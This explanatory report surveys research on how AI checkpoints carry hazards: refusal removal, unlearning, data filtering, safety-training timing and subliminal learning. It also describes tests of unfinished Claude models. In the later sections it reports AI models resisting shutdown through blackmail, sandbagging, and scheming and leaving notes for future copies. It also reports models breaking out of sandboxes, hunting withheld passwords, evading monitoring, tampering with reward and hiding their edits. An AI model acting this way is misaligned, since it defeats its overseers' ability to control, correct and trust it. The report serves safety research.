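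Naderloui and colleagues tested whether an attacker can distinguish text that a model has unlearned from text it never saw. They studied approximate unlearning, focusing on the most vulnerable examples. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of never-seen texts, the attack identified up to 54% of the unlearned seven-word sequences from a set of Wikipedia articles. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* also reports that an auditor can detect unlearned texts with very high confidence. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that a model that can no longer reproduce something may still reveal that its developer chose to remove it.

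Detecting a text leaks less information than recovering it, since the attacker usually needs to have the text already. But if a clinic's model has unlearned one patient's notes, an outsider who detects them might learn that the person had been a patient there and had asked for deletion.

### How far the results carry over

The language models in these experiments are small by current standards, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned them on short datasets for two or three passes, or 11 for the patient records. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a large model may be trained on most of its pretraining documents only once or a few times. A company's old checkpoint could therefore yield much less than 38% of a random news archive. It could also yield more of some texts, such as a notice that appears on thousands of web pages.

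The attacker in these experiments also starts with a lot of information. Someone with part of a leaked document could realistically know the first half of a sentence, and a relative or employer could realistically know a patient's name and date of birth. An attacker with no idea what the developer removed would first have to find suitable prompts, and these experiments didn't test that step.

The old and new models in the experiments are also unusually easy to compare, because they share pretrained weights and training settings and differ only in the missing 10%. Successive versions of a commercial model often differ much more. The test with unrelated text suggests that some extra differences don't matter much, but a new architecture or a fresh pretraining run would probably hide the effect of deleting one record. If so, the second finding applies best to small updates made specifically to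 honour deletion requests.

The first finding depends less on these details. It also applies to dangerous skills, though none of these experiments tested them. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen has little need to compare the old checkpoint with its successor word by word, because they can load the old checkpoint and ask it directly.

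## Experiments on what the finished model inherits from earlier ones

If a company deleted every checkpoint from before the final safety training, the finished model could still carry much of their hazard, because it was trained from one of them. In experiments so far, refusal training has left dangerous knowledge almost intact. Unlearning and training against misbehaviour have had more mixed results. Some traits can also pass to a later model through text that an earlier one wrote.

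### Knowledge behind the refusals

At FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared Meta's Llama-3 chat models with versions whose refusals they had removed. They wanted one number for how much help a model would give someone planning a biological attack, and used this product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

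Accuracy is the share of correct answers to the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark about dangerous knowledge. The multiple-choice questions are mostly harmless on their own, so models rarely refuse them. The scoring program also uses whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, rather than a written answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gets a score.

Compliance is the share of 283 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing. One AI model wrote these questions and another judges the answers. The safety gap is how much the product rises once the refusals are gone.

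Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the released models to as much as 95%. For example, a model with 85% accuracy would score 0.04 if it complied 5% of the time and 0.77 if it complied 90% of the time.

The gap also grew with model size. Most of the released models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. The exception was the 70-billion-weight version, which complied more often than the others. Without refusals, scores rose steadily with size because the larger models could give more knowledgeable answers. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern. A company that tested only its released models would therefore see almost no increase in danger from the smallest to the largest.

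The measure is rough. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing would still score well above zero if it complied. Using the product also means assuming that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the danger.

Removing refusals can damage a model in ways that multiple-choice questions don't detect. Dombrowski and colleagues removed them with two published methods. One, a form of fine-tuning, typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other, which edits the weights directly, hardly affected quality.

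Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 date from 2024 and had ordinary refusal training. Safeguards designed to resist tampering might leave a smaller gap, although Dombrowski and colleagues cite later work that found these safeguards fairly brittle too.

The companion article, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), calls the stripped versions "helpful-only" models. For models like these, deleting the helpful-only file would not remove the hazard, because the finished weights contain nearly all of the same knowledge. For the same reason, an older checkpoint adds little for a thief who already has the finished weights.

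### Two histories with the same refusal rate

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily they relapse. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models from three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older Alibaba family. One model in each pair received only safety training, on 1,000 examples of safe answers. The other was first trained on harmful answers to the same prompts, then given the same safety training. Both models in every pair complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test.

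Yang and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on harmful examples. The "clean" models had previously received only the safety training, while the "exposed" models had received harmful training before it. The table shows how often each kind complied with harmful requests afterwards, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Clean, after 200 examples | Exposed, after 200 examples | Clean, after 1,000 examples | Exposed, after 1,000 examples |
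|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion weights | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The exposed models relapsed faster at first. The difference was largest for the middle size, at about 12 percentage points after 200 examples, and had vanished by 800 examples. For the largest size, the difference was positive throughout but often no bigger than the variation between runs, and three runs are too few to be sure of an effect that small.

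The clean models relapsed badly too. At the middle size, the clean model reached about three quarters of the exposed model's rate after 200 examples. So shallow safety training caused most of the weakness, and the earlier exposure made it somewhat worse.

The safety training was light even for this kind of experiment. Each stage went through its 1,000 examples once at the same learning rate, but the harmful stage used batches of 4 and the safety stage used batches of 64. As a result, the harmful stage updated the weights 250 times and the safety stage only about 16 times. Longer safety training might erase more of the harmful stage's effects.

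Yang and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models before the second round of harmful training. Their probe lists the 20 words that a model's intermediate calculations most strongly point to. An AI judge then counts the words that name a harmful goal or a means of reaching it. The exposed models' lists contained slightly more of these words at all three model sizes. The largest average difference was 0.106 words per list, or one extra word in every nine or ten lists.

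In one case, an exposed model refused a request while the probe picked up "phishing". After 200 more harmful examples, the model answered the same request and used that word. However, the researchers chose this case after seeing the later answers. A model also has to represent phishing to recognise that it should refuse the request.

The probe's results were also uneven. In the largest models, the exposed version had fewer harmful words than the clean one in two of the eight categories, and a simpler way of reading the calculations showed no difference in the smallest models. The relapse test is better evidence that history matters. For anyone who fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained, it means that a model with a low refusal-failure rate may still have a history that makes it easier to corrupt.

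### Erasing a skill, or training a new model without it

Unlearning, unlike refusal training, is meant to remove knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works on Korean, a skill that is easy to measure.

Researchers trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean. They also trained an English-only model of the same design to show what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, training each to give the same probabilities as that model on both English and Korean text. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights.

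Both students behaved almost exactly like their teacher. Lee and colleagues then gave all three models some training in Korean. The formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly. The student that had started from random weights needed about as long as the English-only model, which had never learned Korean. The same thing happened when the skill to remove was multiplication and division and the skill to keep was addition and subtraction.

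So two models can give the same answers but differ in the abilities their weights retain. Training changes weights only until the outputs match. In a model that can already use Korean, a small change that blocks the skill is probably enough, and most of what the model learned about the language stays in the weights. A model that starts from random weights has no such skill to block, and imitating a teacher that can't use Korean doesn't train it to use the language.

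A developer normally has no perfect teacher to copy, and if it had one, it could release that model instead. Lee and colleagues therefore applied one of three ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher for a new student. The students were much harder to retrain than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard to retrain as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted data.

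Distillation passes on whatever the teacher model still does, so a poor teacher limits the result. In the arithmetic test, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another method left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that teacher was easier to retrain.

Starting again from random weights costs a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues tried going only part of the way. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

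θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

θ_unlearned stands for the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The weights don't change when α = 0, and they return to random values when α = 1 and β = 1. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one until the wanted skills return.

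Larger values of α made the unwanted skill harder to recover, but the repair took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The developer also had to label far less data, only 0.01% of the pretraining text. Two earlier methods designed to withstand retraining lost much of their effect when Lee and colleagues trained the models for longer.

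The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge in a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The model relearned more slowly than it did after ordinary unlearning alone, but it lost 4.88% on a broad test of general knowledge, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they didn't repair the model for long enough, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. A company with more computing power could check this, but the result doesn't yet show that UNDO works well on a large model.

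All these tests also measure how fast a skill comes back. A determined attacker with enough data can teach Korean, or anything else, to a model that has never seen it. Durable unlearning can only take away the head start, but that matters a lot if the skill is rare and good examples of it are hard to find.

Unlearning and distillation leave the original model unchanged. The developer in the Korean example ends up with three models: the original bilingual one, the unlearned teacher, which can quickly relearn Korean, and the new student. Only the student is reasonably safe, and the teacher is a second unsafe model that didn't exist before.

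### Copies with fewer bits

Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, which can erase small changes. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3. If unlearning moved most weights this little, a compressed copy of the unlearned model would be nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original, and some of the lost knowledge could return without any attack or fine-tuning.

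Finer rounding reduces this problem. A student trained from random weights should also be less prone to it, since its weights were never close to the original's. But for a model unlearned in place, a good test result on the full-size version is weak evidence about a heavily compressed one, so a developer that releases both versions should test each of them.

Compression doesn't reliably remove dangerous knowledge either. Dombrowski and colleagues lacked the hardware to fine-tune the largest Llama-3 model at full size, so they used a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight. With its refusals removed, that copy still had the highest biology score of the Llama-3 models.

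### Misbehaviour that survives later training

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, an early and influential test of whether safety training can remove a model's misbehaviour. They trained language models to act maliciously in secret, then tried their best to remove this behaviour with alignment training, but some of the deception survived. That April, the company reported that a simple probe of the models' internal calculations could detect when they were about to misbehave. Such a probe helps only if developers know to look for the problem, as these researchers did because they had planted it.

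Misbehaviour that nobody planted is closer to what an interim model might pass on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model family, had the problem too.

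According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the main reason was that nearly all of the alignment training was ordinary chat, with no examples in which the model used tools to act on its own. That had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models. To check the explanation, the researchers ran a smaller version of this training on a smaller model. Its misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more of the same training would probably have made little difference.

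Chat-based final safety training can therefore leave a model's bad habits nearly unchanged in agentic tasks, where it works through a series of steps with tools. Tests that use only chat questions won't reveal these habits.

Anthropic has also tried making the problem worse on purpose. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company used RL to train an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments, which are automated tasks that score the model's work. All 80 had flaws that let a model earn reward by cheating. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of them during actual training runs, and reviewers had found the flaws in the rest.

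Anthropic tested the resulting model in simulations where another AI model simulated the computer systems. To get a high score, the tested model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated servers, including some belonging to other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building bioweapons to please a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat.

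Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the checkpoint from before this training and on several of its public models. None of them misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier checkpoint shows that the extra training caused most of the change. In this case the earlier checkpoint is safer, so going back to it would be a remedy.

Anthropic also found that alignment training environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and the drive to seek reward. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such training can eliminate either one, or that it works as well in a final pass as it does when mixed in from the start.

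This experiment involved far more reward hacking than a normal training run does. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in April 2026, it flagged a little over 10% of them, for problems that included broken tasks as well as reward hacking. The simulated attacks therefore show what a badly contaminated run could produce, not how an ordinary Claude model behaves. The evidence also comes from the company that makes the models, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment because they don't have the weights or the environments.

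A milder version may still have reached released models. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments it failed to catch contributed to incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment, and it has since added tests for this behaviour.

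### Traits that pass through generated text

A model can also inherit a trait from an earlier one without sharing any files with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the basic test. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers enthusiastically that it is the cat.

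The effect extends beyond harmless traits such as a fondness for cats. Cloud and colleagues also trained a student on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, using only reasoning that looked aligned. According to Anthropic's summary, this can make the student misaligned too.

Subliminal learning matters for any company that uses an interim model to write training data. Suppose a checkpoint has learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the company uses it to write 100,000 worked solutions for the next model. Staff remove every solution with visible cheating. If subliminal learning applies, training on the remaining solutions could still pass on part of the habit, and nobody could detect it by reading them.

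Anthropic already trains new models on text from older ones, as it did with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though that doesn't mean a bad trait passed from one to the other.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same origin. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the two came from different base models. A company is therefore most exposed when one checkpoint of a model generates data for another, and least exposed when the data comes from an unrelated model. The need for a shared origin also helps explain why distillation passes on a trait here but removed a skill in the Korean experiment. Lee and colleagues used a student that started from random weights, so it had no weights in common with its teacher.

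The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Researchers found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and also in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect is less of a risk for a company that trains all of its next model's weights. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on the largest models are hard to explain.

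While that remains unsettled, a developer can at least record which checkpoint wrote each batch of training data. If the developer later finds that a checkpoint was cheating, it can delete that checkpoint and return to an earlier one, but the text the deleted checkpoint wrote will stay in the training data unless someone can identify and remove it.

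## Experiments on safety measures applied earlier in training

A checkpoint reflects only the training done before it was saved, so developers have to apply safety measures before then to make the checkpoint itself safer.

In a run like Olmo 3's, with about 44 days of pretraining, a data filter in place from the first day affects every checkpoint, while safety examples added on day 30 affect only the checkpoints from then on. How much safer the affected checkpoints become depends on the measure.

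### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

The most direct early measure is to remove dangerous documents before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which an AI model picked out from 15,231 papers on risky biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The "strong" version of the filter removes the rest. The "weak" version sends them to a small classifier, which removes only those that look dangerous. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

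The blocklist, which includes terms such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", caught 98% of the risky papers in tests. But when the test set included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The table gives their scores on two versions of the WMDP biology test, where random guessing gets about 25%. In the first version, the researchers show the model all four answers together. In the second, they score each answer separately, which makes it harder to guess from the wording. The last column gives the average score on four tests of general ability.

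| Filter | Biology, answers together | Biology, answers separate | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong in pretraining, weak in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models do about as well as guessing, and their performance elsewhere dropped little or not at all. None of these models had instruction tuning, so they are close to the base models that refusal training late in the process leaves unprotected.

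O'Brien and colleagues also published checkpoints from the end of pretraining, before midtraining. Like every other checkpoint from a filtered run, these were never trained on the removed documents, so a thief can't get around the filter by choosing an earlier checkpoint. The developer must also filter every later dataset, because one unfiltered batch in midtraining could put the knowledge into all the checkpoints that follow.

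Anthropic's results were more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced harmful capability by 33%. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the 33% is the reduction in the model's advantage over guessing, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the filter would work on a strong model.

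The study by Chen and colleagues also showed how hard filters are to check. Of the six classifiers they compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but AI models had written all the test documents. When they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They instead chose a smaller classifier that they had trained on labelled examples.

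Outsiders know little about what companies filter. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model says the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big labs are "incredibly secretive" about this. As of August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues knew of several developers that had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

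### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker with a filtered checkpoint can try to train it on the material it missed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two passes over the risky biology papers, a total of about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

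The study also compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a late safety method that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking fail. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores at all, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

The attack's 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but argue that good data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The difficulty of getting data would stop an amateur but probably not a government.

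More precise filters may work better. A long, harmless article can contain two dangerous sentences, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because models small enough for their budget have no measurable dangerous skills.

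They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering reduced this to about one 7,000th of the computing power used to train the filtered model, and document filtering reduced it to about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion weights is tiny by commercial standards. The token-filtered model also resisted fine-tuning about ten times better than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

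A developer can go beyond filtering and suppress a subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To make a suppressed model with 1 billion weights match one trained on unfiltered text, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone.

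Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with an AI model's help and gave the filtered models each question along with a paper's abstract containing the answer. The models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

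O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact but is less clear for a stack of specialist papers, which a capable model could help a novice understand and combine.

### Teaching a model to be safe during pretraining

Removing text from training data works less well against bad behaviour. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues released models trained on data filtered to remove harmful content. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of these models by fine-tuning, the variants weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models.

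O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specialist knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas being rude or going along with a bad request takes no precise knowledge. A model may need some exposure to harmful material to learn to refuse requests for it. Such exposure seems to matter less for technical subjects, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

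*Safety Pretraining* therefore rewrites harmful text as well as deleting it. An AI model rewrites harmful pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and turns the worst pages into short conversations in which an assistant refuses and, where possible, offers something safer. A further variant inserts a special marker at random points in harmful passages so that the model being trained learns to associate the marker with danger.

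The marker enables SafeBeam, a safer way of generating text. SafeBeam writes several drafts at once and repeatedly drops those in which the model assigns the marker a high probability of coming next.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. One run used the rewritten material from the beginning. Two others started with only safe text and added the rewritten material later, one after 20% of the tokens and the other after 60%. A fourth used only safe text throughout.

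The researchers tested the base models by giving them the openings of harmful texts and checking how they continued. With ordinary sampling, the runs that started at 20% and 60% produced the safest base models, and the run on safe text alone produced the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best.

For a stolen checkpoint, the result with ordinary sampling is the relevant one, since a thief has no reason to use SafeBeam. But the best starting point for the finished base model may be a poor one for earlier checkpoints. In the run that started at 60%, every checkpoint from the first 360 billion tokens had seen only safe text, and training only on safe text produced the least safe finished model. The earlier checkpoints are less capable, and Sam and colleagues compared only finished base models, so we don't know how those checkpoints would behave. A developer worried about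 all of its checkpoints would probably do better to start at 20% than at 60%.

After instruction tuning, the middle starts were still the safest with ordinary sampling. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which can weaken refusals, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting early didn't make the models noticeably less capable. The run with rewritten material from the beginning had the highest average on general tests, 37.2%, compared with 35.6% for the 60% start.

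Runs that introduced safety material earlier also used more of it in total, so timing wasn't the only difference. But more material didn't consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters too.

### Whether early safety training lasts

If safety training is moved earlier, the training that follows could undo it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied whether this happens in models that act through simulated tools.

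Most of the tasks were legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user asks the model to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Before any extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

Plaut trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, first for safety and then for helpfulness. He measured how much of the safety gain survived:

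persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Each S is a safety score from 0 to 3: S_safe after safety training alone, S_help after helpfulness training alone, and S_both after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If S_safe is 2.5, S_help is 1.5 and S_both is 2.34, the model has kept (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%, of the gain from safety training.

The actual average was also 84%, both at the usual training setting and at one that let the weights move further. Individual results ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%. In the opposite order, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained (4% at the usual setting and 11% at the looser one).

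The order of training also determines what kind of intermediate checkpoint the developer has stored. If helpfulness training comes first, that checkpoint is helpful but careless, much like one from just before a final safety pass. If safety training comes first, the checkpoint is cautious, but the later helpfulness training removes 16% of the safety gain. Even then, the developer has the original model, and all four original models did poorly on safety.

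Plaut had expected the opposite result, because earlier studies of chat models had repeatedly found that more training weakens refusals, even when the new data is harmless. Both results can be true, because those studies measured whether a model answers harmful requests, while his tasks mostly measure whether it is careful with reasonable ones. The amount of weakening also varies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data weakened refusals only modestly.

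Plaut's study also has weaknesses. It covers one benchmark and one training method, and he hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case the safety gain survived because it was barely tested.

Anthropic tried a different early measure while trying to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers in fictional dilemmas. The company suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, including from science fiction in which they behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

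The researchers trained a base model on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. After a little ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed in 19% of tests, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model hadn't just learned from them how to respond in the tests.

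Anthropic then ran RL on four versions of a small model, three of which had been through the document training. Those three kept their advantage through RL. However, the researchers picked RL tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so RL pushed in the same direction as the documents. A long run of RL on programming tasks would be a harder test. Anthropic doesn't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

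This training also comes after pretraining, so it can protect the checkpoints from instruction tuning and RL but not the base model.

### Not making a helpful-only model

For some models, the earliest possible safety measure is never to create them. One suggestion for preventing a few people inside an AI company from using its models to seize power is that the company never make a helpful-only model. It would train its models from the start to resist misuse, including by its own staff. If safety training began during pretraining, there might also never be a fully trained base model without it.

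However, evaluators need helpful-only models to measure a model's full ability, and Anthropic used one to evaluate Opus 4.6. Safety researchers also use them. Chen and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of dangerous documents to test their filters.

As a compromise, a company can fine-tune a helpful-only model for each test and delete it afterwards. Keeping the file for two weeks instead of a year cuts the time in which someone could steal or misuse it by about 96%. Making it again should be fairly cheap, judging by how easily FAR.AI's researchers removed refusals from finished models. Deletion helps more against employees, who might have access to a helpful-only tool but no permission to fine-tune the main model, than against a thief who has the finished weights and could fine-tune them.

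The compromise would require companies to change their habits, since Anthropic was still using the helpful-only Opus 4.5 when it examined the next model.

Training a model to resist its own developers could also make its values hard to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A developer can avoid this by training the model only to refuse particular kinds of help, but a determined employee may then find a kind that the training doesn't cover.

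### Hazards that early measures miss

A model can learn some dangerous skills through RL without reading anything new about them. It can get better at breaking into computers, and it can learn to cheat, as in Anthropic's experiment with flawed environments. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or cheat in training. This might make a model less inclined to start cheating, but it would still learn to cheat from a task that rewards cheating.

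Other knowledge is both dangerous and useful. Research on how viruses spread helps people make vaccines, and a filter strict enough to remove the dangerous parts will also remove some of the useful ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, overly aggressive filtering reduced performance most in chemistry and biology. A company that sells a model to drug researchers may not accept that loss.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a possible way around this for models that stay on a company's servers. The company could train the model without the sensitive material and keep that material in a database the model can search only when working for trusted users. Leaked or stolen weights would then be less dangerous, though the company would have to guard the database.

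Filtering pretraining data does not change checkpoints trained before a company adopted it, and applying it to an existing model means repeating pretraining from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues published an unfiltered model along with the filtered ones so that others could compare them. The risk is small because this research model is weaker than many already available.

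## Tests of checkpoints taken during training

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers built to answer a particular question. Companies also test their products at several points during training, and Anthropic has published some of what it and outside testers found in unfinished Claude models. These tests are good evidence about whether an unfinished model is hazardous, but much weaker evidence about why the finished model behaves differently.

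### Claude Opus 4 and the missing dataset

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic tested broadly for alignment problems such as hidden goals, deception and sabotage. The company ran these tests throughout fine-tuning. To reduce the risk of blind spots, it also hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot.

When Apollo's system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) invited the relevant kind of reasoning, the snapshot engaged in sabotage and deception fairly readily. It deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, it sometimes doubled down on the deception. If it found out that a high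 test score would lead to unlearning or withdrawal, it could also deliberately do badly to avoid that.

Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still advised against deploying the snapshot, publicly or inside the company, because it schemed so often when deception was useful. A final round of safety training just before public release would have come too late to meet the advice about internal use.

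Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself. It attributed most of it to the early snapshots obeying harmful system prompts far too easily. Some early candidates would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted. In a reply to Apollo quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Anthropic explained that it had not yet dealt with this problem in the snapshot Apollo tested.

Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training, which may have been part of the cause. It restored the data, made several other rounds of changes, and concluded that the finished model was about as cautious with harmful instructions as earlier Claude models.

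In rare contexts, an early checkpoint also took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's research papers, probably because the company had trained it on public transcripts from that research. Further changes largely removed this behavior too.

Other problems remained in the finished model. Once Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did little to penalise this, and added a specific fix only very late. In the fictional blackmail dilemma, the model blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed that scenario so that the model's only alternative was to accept being replaced.

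A commentator in the forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to hire Apollo for the early snapshot but not for the final evaluations. If Apollo never repeated its tests on the final model, there is no like-for-like measure of how much the scheming fell.

Anthropic (2025) later published a pilot report, reviewed by METR, on possible sabotage by the finished Opus 4. Anthropic rated the risk that such sabotage would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". The reasons included the model's lack of consistent dangerous goals, but also its unreliability on long tasks and inability to hide complex plans. Apollo had also thought the early snapshot too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the two versions may have differed less in danger than in behaviour.

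### Claude Mythos Preview, in use before it was finished

Weak capability offered less reassurance about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. Nearly all, including all the severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model. Staff had tested these versions extensively and some outside pilot users had access to them, but Anthropic had not yet applied what turned out to be some of its most effective training.

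In most of the incidents, a model took drastic steps to finish a task. Some versions searched a computer's memory for passwords that staff had deliberately withheld, or got around restrictions on their actions. One posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. Another was asked to stop one evaluation and stopped all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running.

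In a test, a simulated user told one version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then, without being asked, published details of its method on several obscure public websites. The computer was separate from the systems that held the model's weights.

In a few cases the model hid what it had done. One version found a way to edit files without permission, then made sure the changes wouldn't appear in the project's history.

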